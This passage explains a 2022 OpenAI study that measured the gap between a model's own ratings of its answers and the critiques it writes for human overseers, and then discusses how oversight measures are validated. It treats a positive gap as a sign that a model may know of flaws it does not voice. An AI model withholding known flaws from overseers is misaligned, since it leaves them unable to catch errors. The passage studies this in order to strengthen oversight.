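A model may recognise that an answer is poor but fail to write a criticism that helps a person see why. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an OpenAI study, proposed measuring this gap. The researchers trained models to answer questions, rate whether an answer had flaws that people would criticise, and write critiques.

Researchers have compared a model's ratings of its own answers with its critiques of them. They took two of the model's answers to each question and chose between them in two ways, keeping either the answer that the model rated higher or the one whose critique people judged less serious. They then compared the quality of the answers that each method kept. For example, if a model solved 60 per cent of problems, and choosing by rating raised this to 75 per cent while choosing by critique raised it to 68, the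 7-point gap would suggest that the ratings contain information that the critiques don't convey to people. Closing this gap would matter for oversight because a critique can only help an overseer with flaws that the model puts into words.

The gap was positive for summaries and for logic puzzles in which the model had to make a formula true. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same as model size increased. The models date from 2022, so the gap sizes are out of date, but the method of measuring them is still usable.

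A positive gap does not prove that a model is holding back a specific criticism. The model might rate a summary poorly because it recognises the style of a writer whose work people often criticise, without having found any flaw in the summary. A negative gap is possible partly because the critique method gets help from a person who checks the critiques, while the ratings get no such help.

Measuring the gap also requires a way to judge the answers that each method keeps. A program judged the answers to the puzzles and arithmetic. For summaries, the team relied on people and warned that their judgments might be flawed. In another of the study's experiments, people who saw AI-written critiques found flaws in 78 per cent of the model's summaries, compared with 54 per cent for people who didn't see them. The critiques may have helped people notice more real flaws, or led them to accept more petty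 ones.

The team therefore asked some writers to plant a subtle flaw in a summary. People with AI critiques found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent without them. This is better evidence that the critiques helped, and the team could collect it because the writers had supplied a partial answer key.

### Checking the checks

Paleka and colleagues wanted a measure for forecasts about the distant future, but they could validate it only on questions that resolved by August 2024. Gorbett and Jana used standard benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues chose finance partly because professional exams have clear answers. Anyone who applies these results to target tasks without an answer key has to assume that the measures work equally well there, although the measures were supposed to make that kind of assumption unnecessary.

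The earlier formula for selection bias applies here, with the measure's success rate in place of the protocol's benefit. Suppose that comparing two models' answers catches 60 per cent of overseers' errors on checkable tasks but 20 per cent on the rest, perhaps because models share more mistakes on questions that nobody has settled. If a fifth of target tasks are checkable and errors are equally common on all tasks, the measure catches $0.2 \times 60 + 0.8 \times 20 = 28$ per cent of errors overall, whereas a validation study on checkable tasks alone would find 60 per cent.

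Some conclusions don't depend on any validation study, because they follow from logic or from the way the researchers collected the data.

| Measure | What follows without validation | What still needs evidence from questions with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Contradictory answers include at least one error | Consistent answers are more likely to be right |
| Ruled-out options | The accuracy formula, given random assignment and correct rejections | Specialists' rejections are correct |
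| Disagreement between models | Two incompatible answers can't both be right | Agreement or low surprise is a sign of a right answer |
| Critiques | A flaw that a person can verify is a real flaw | An answer without an accepted critique has no serious flaw |

Only the ruled-out options give an estimate of accuracy from the first column alone, and that estimate still assumes the specialists are right. The other measures can prove that some judgments are wrong, but not that a judgment is right, so they are better suited to rejecting a safety assessment than to approving one.

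Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample from any new field before relying on consistency there. This is good advice where answers are expensive but obtainable, since a few dozen expert investigations could show whether consistency still goes with accuracy. It doesn't help where checking is dangerous or where experts share the models' mistakes.

Researchers can sometimes get the missing evidence by waiting. Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Researchers can score models on those checks now and find out in 2028 whether the more consistent models were also more accurate over several years.
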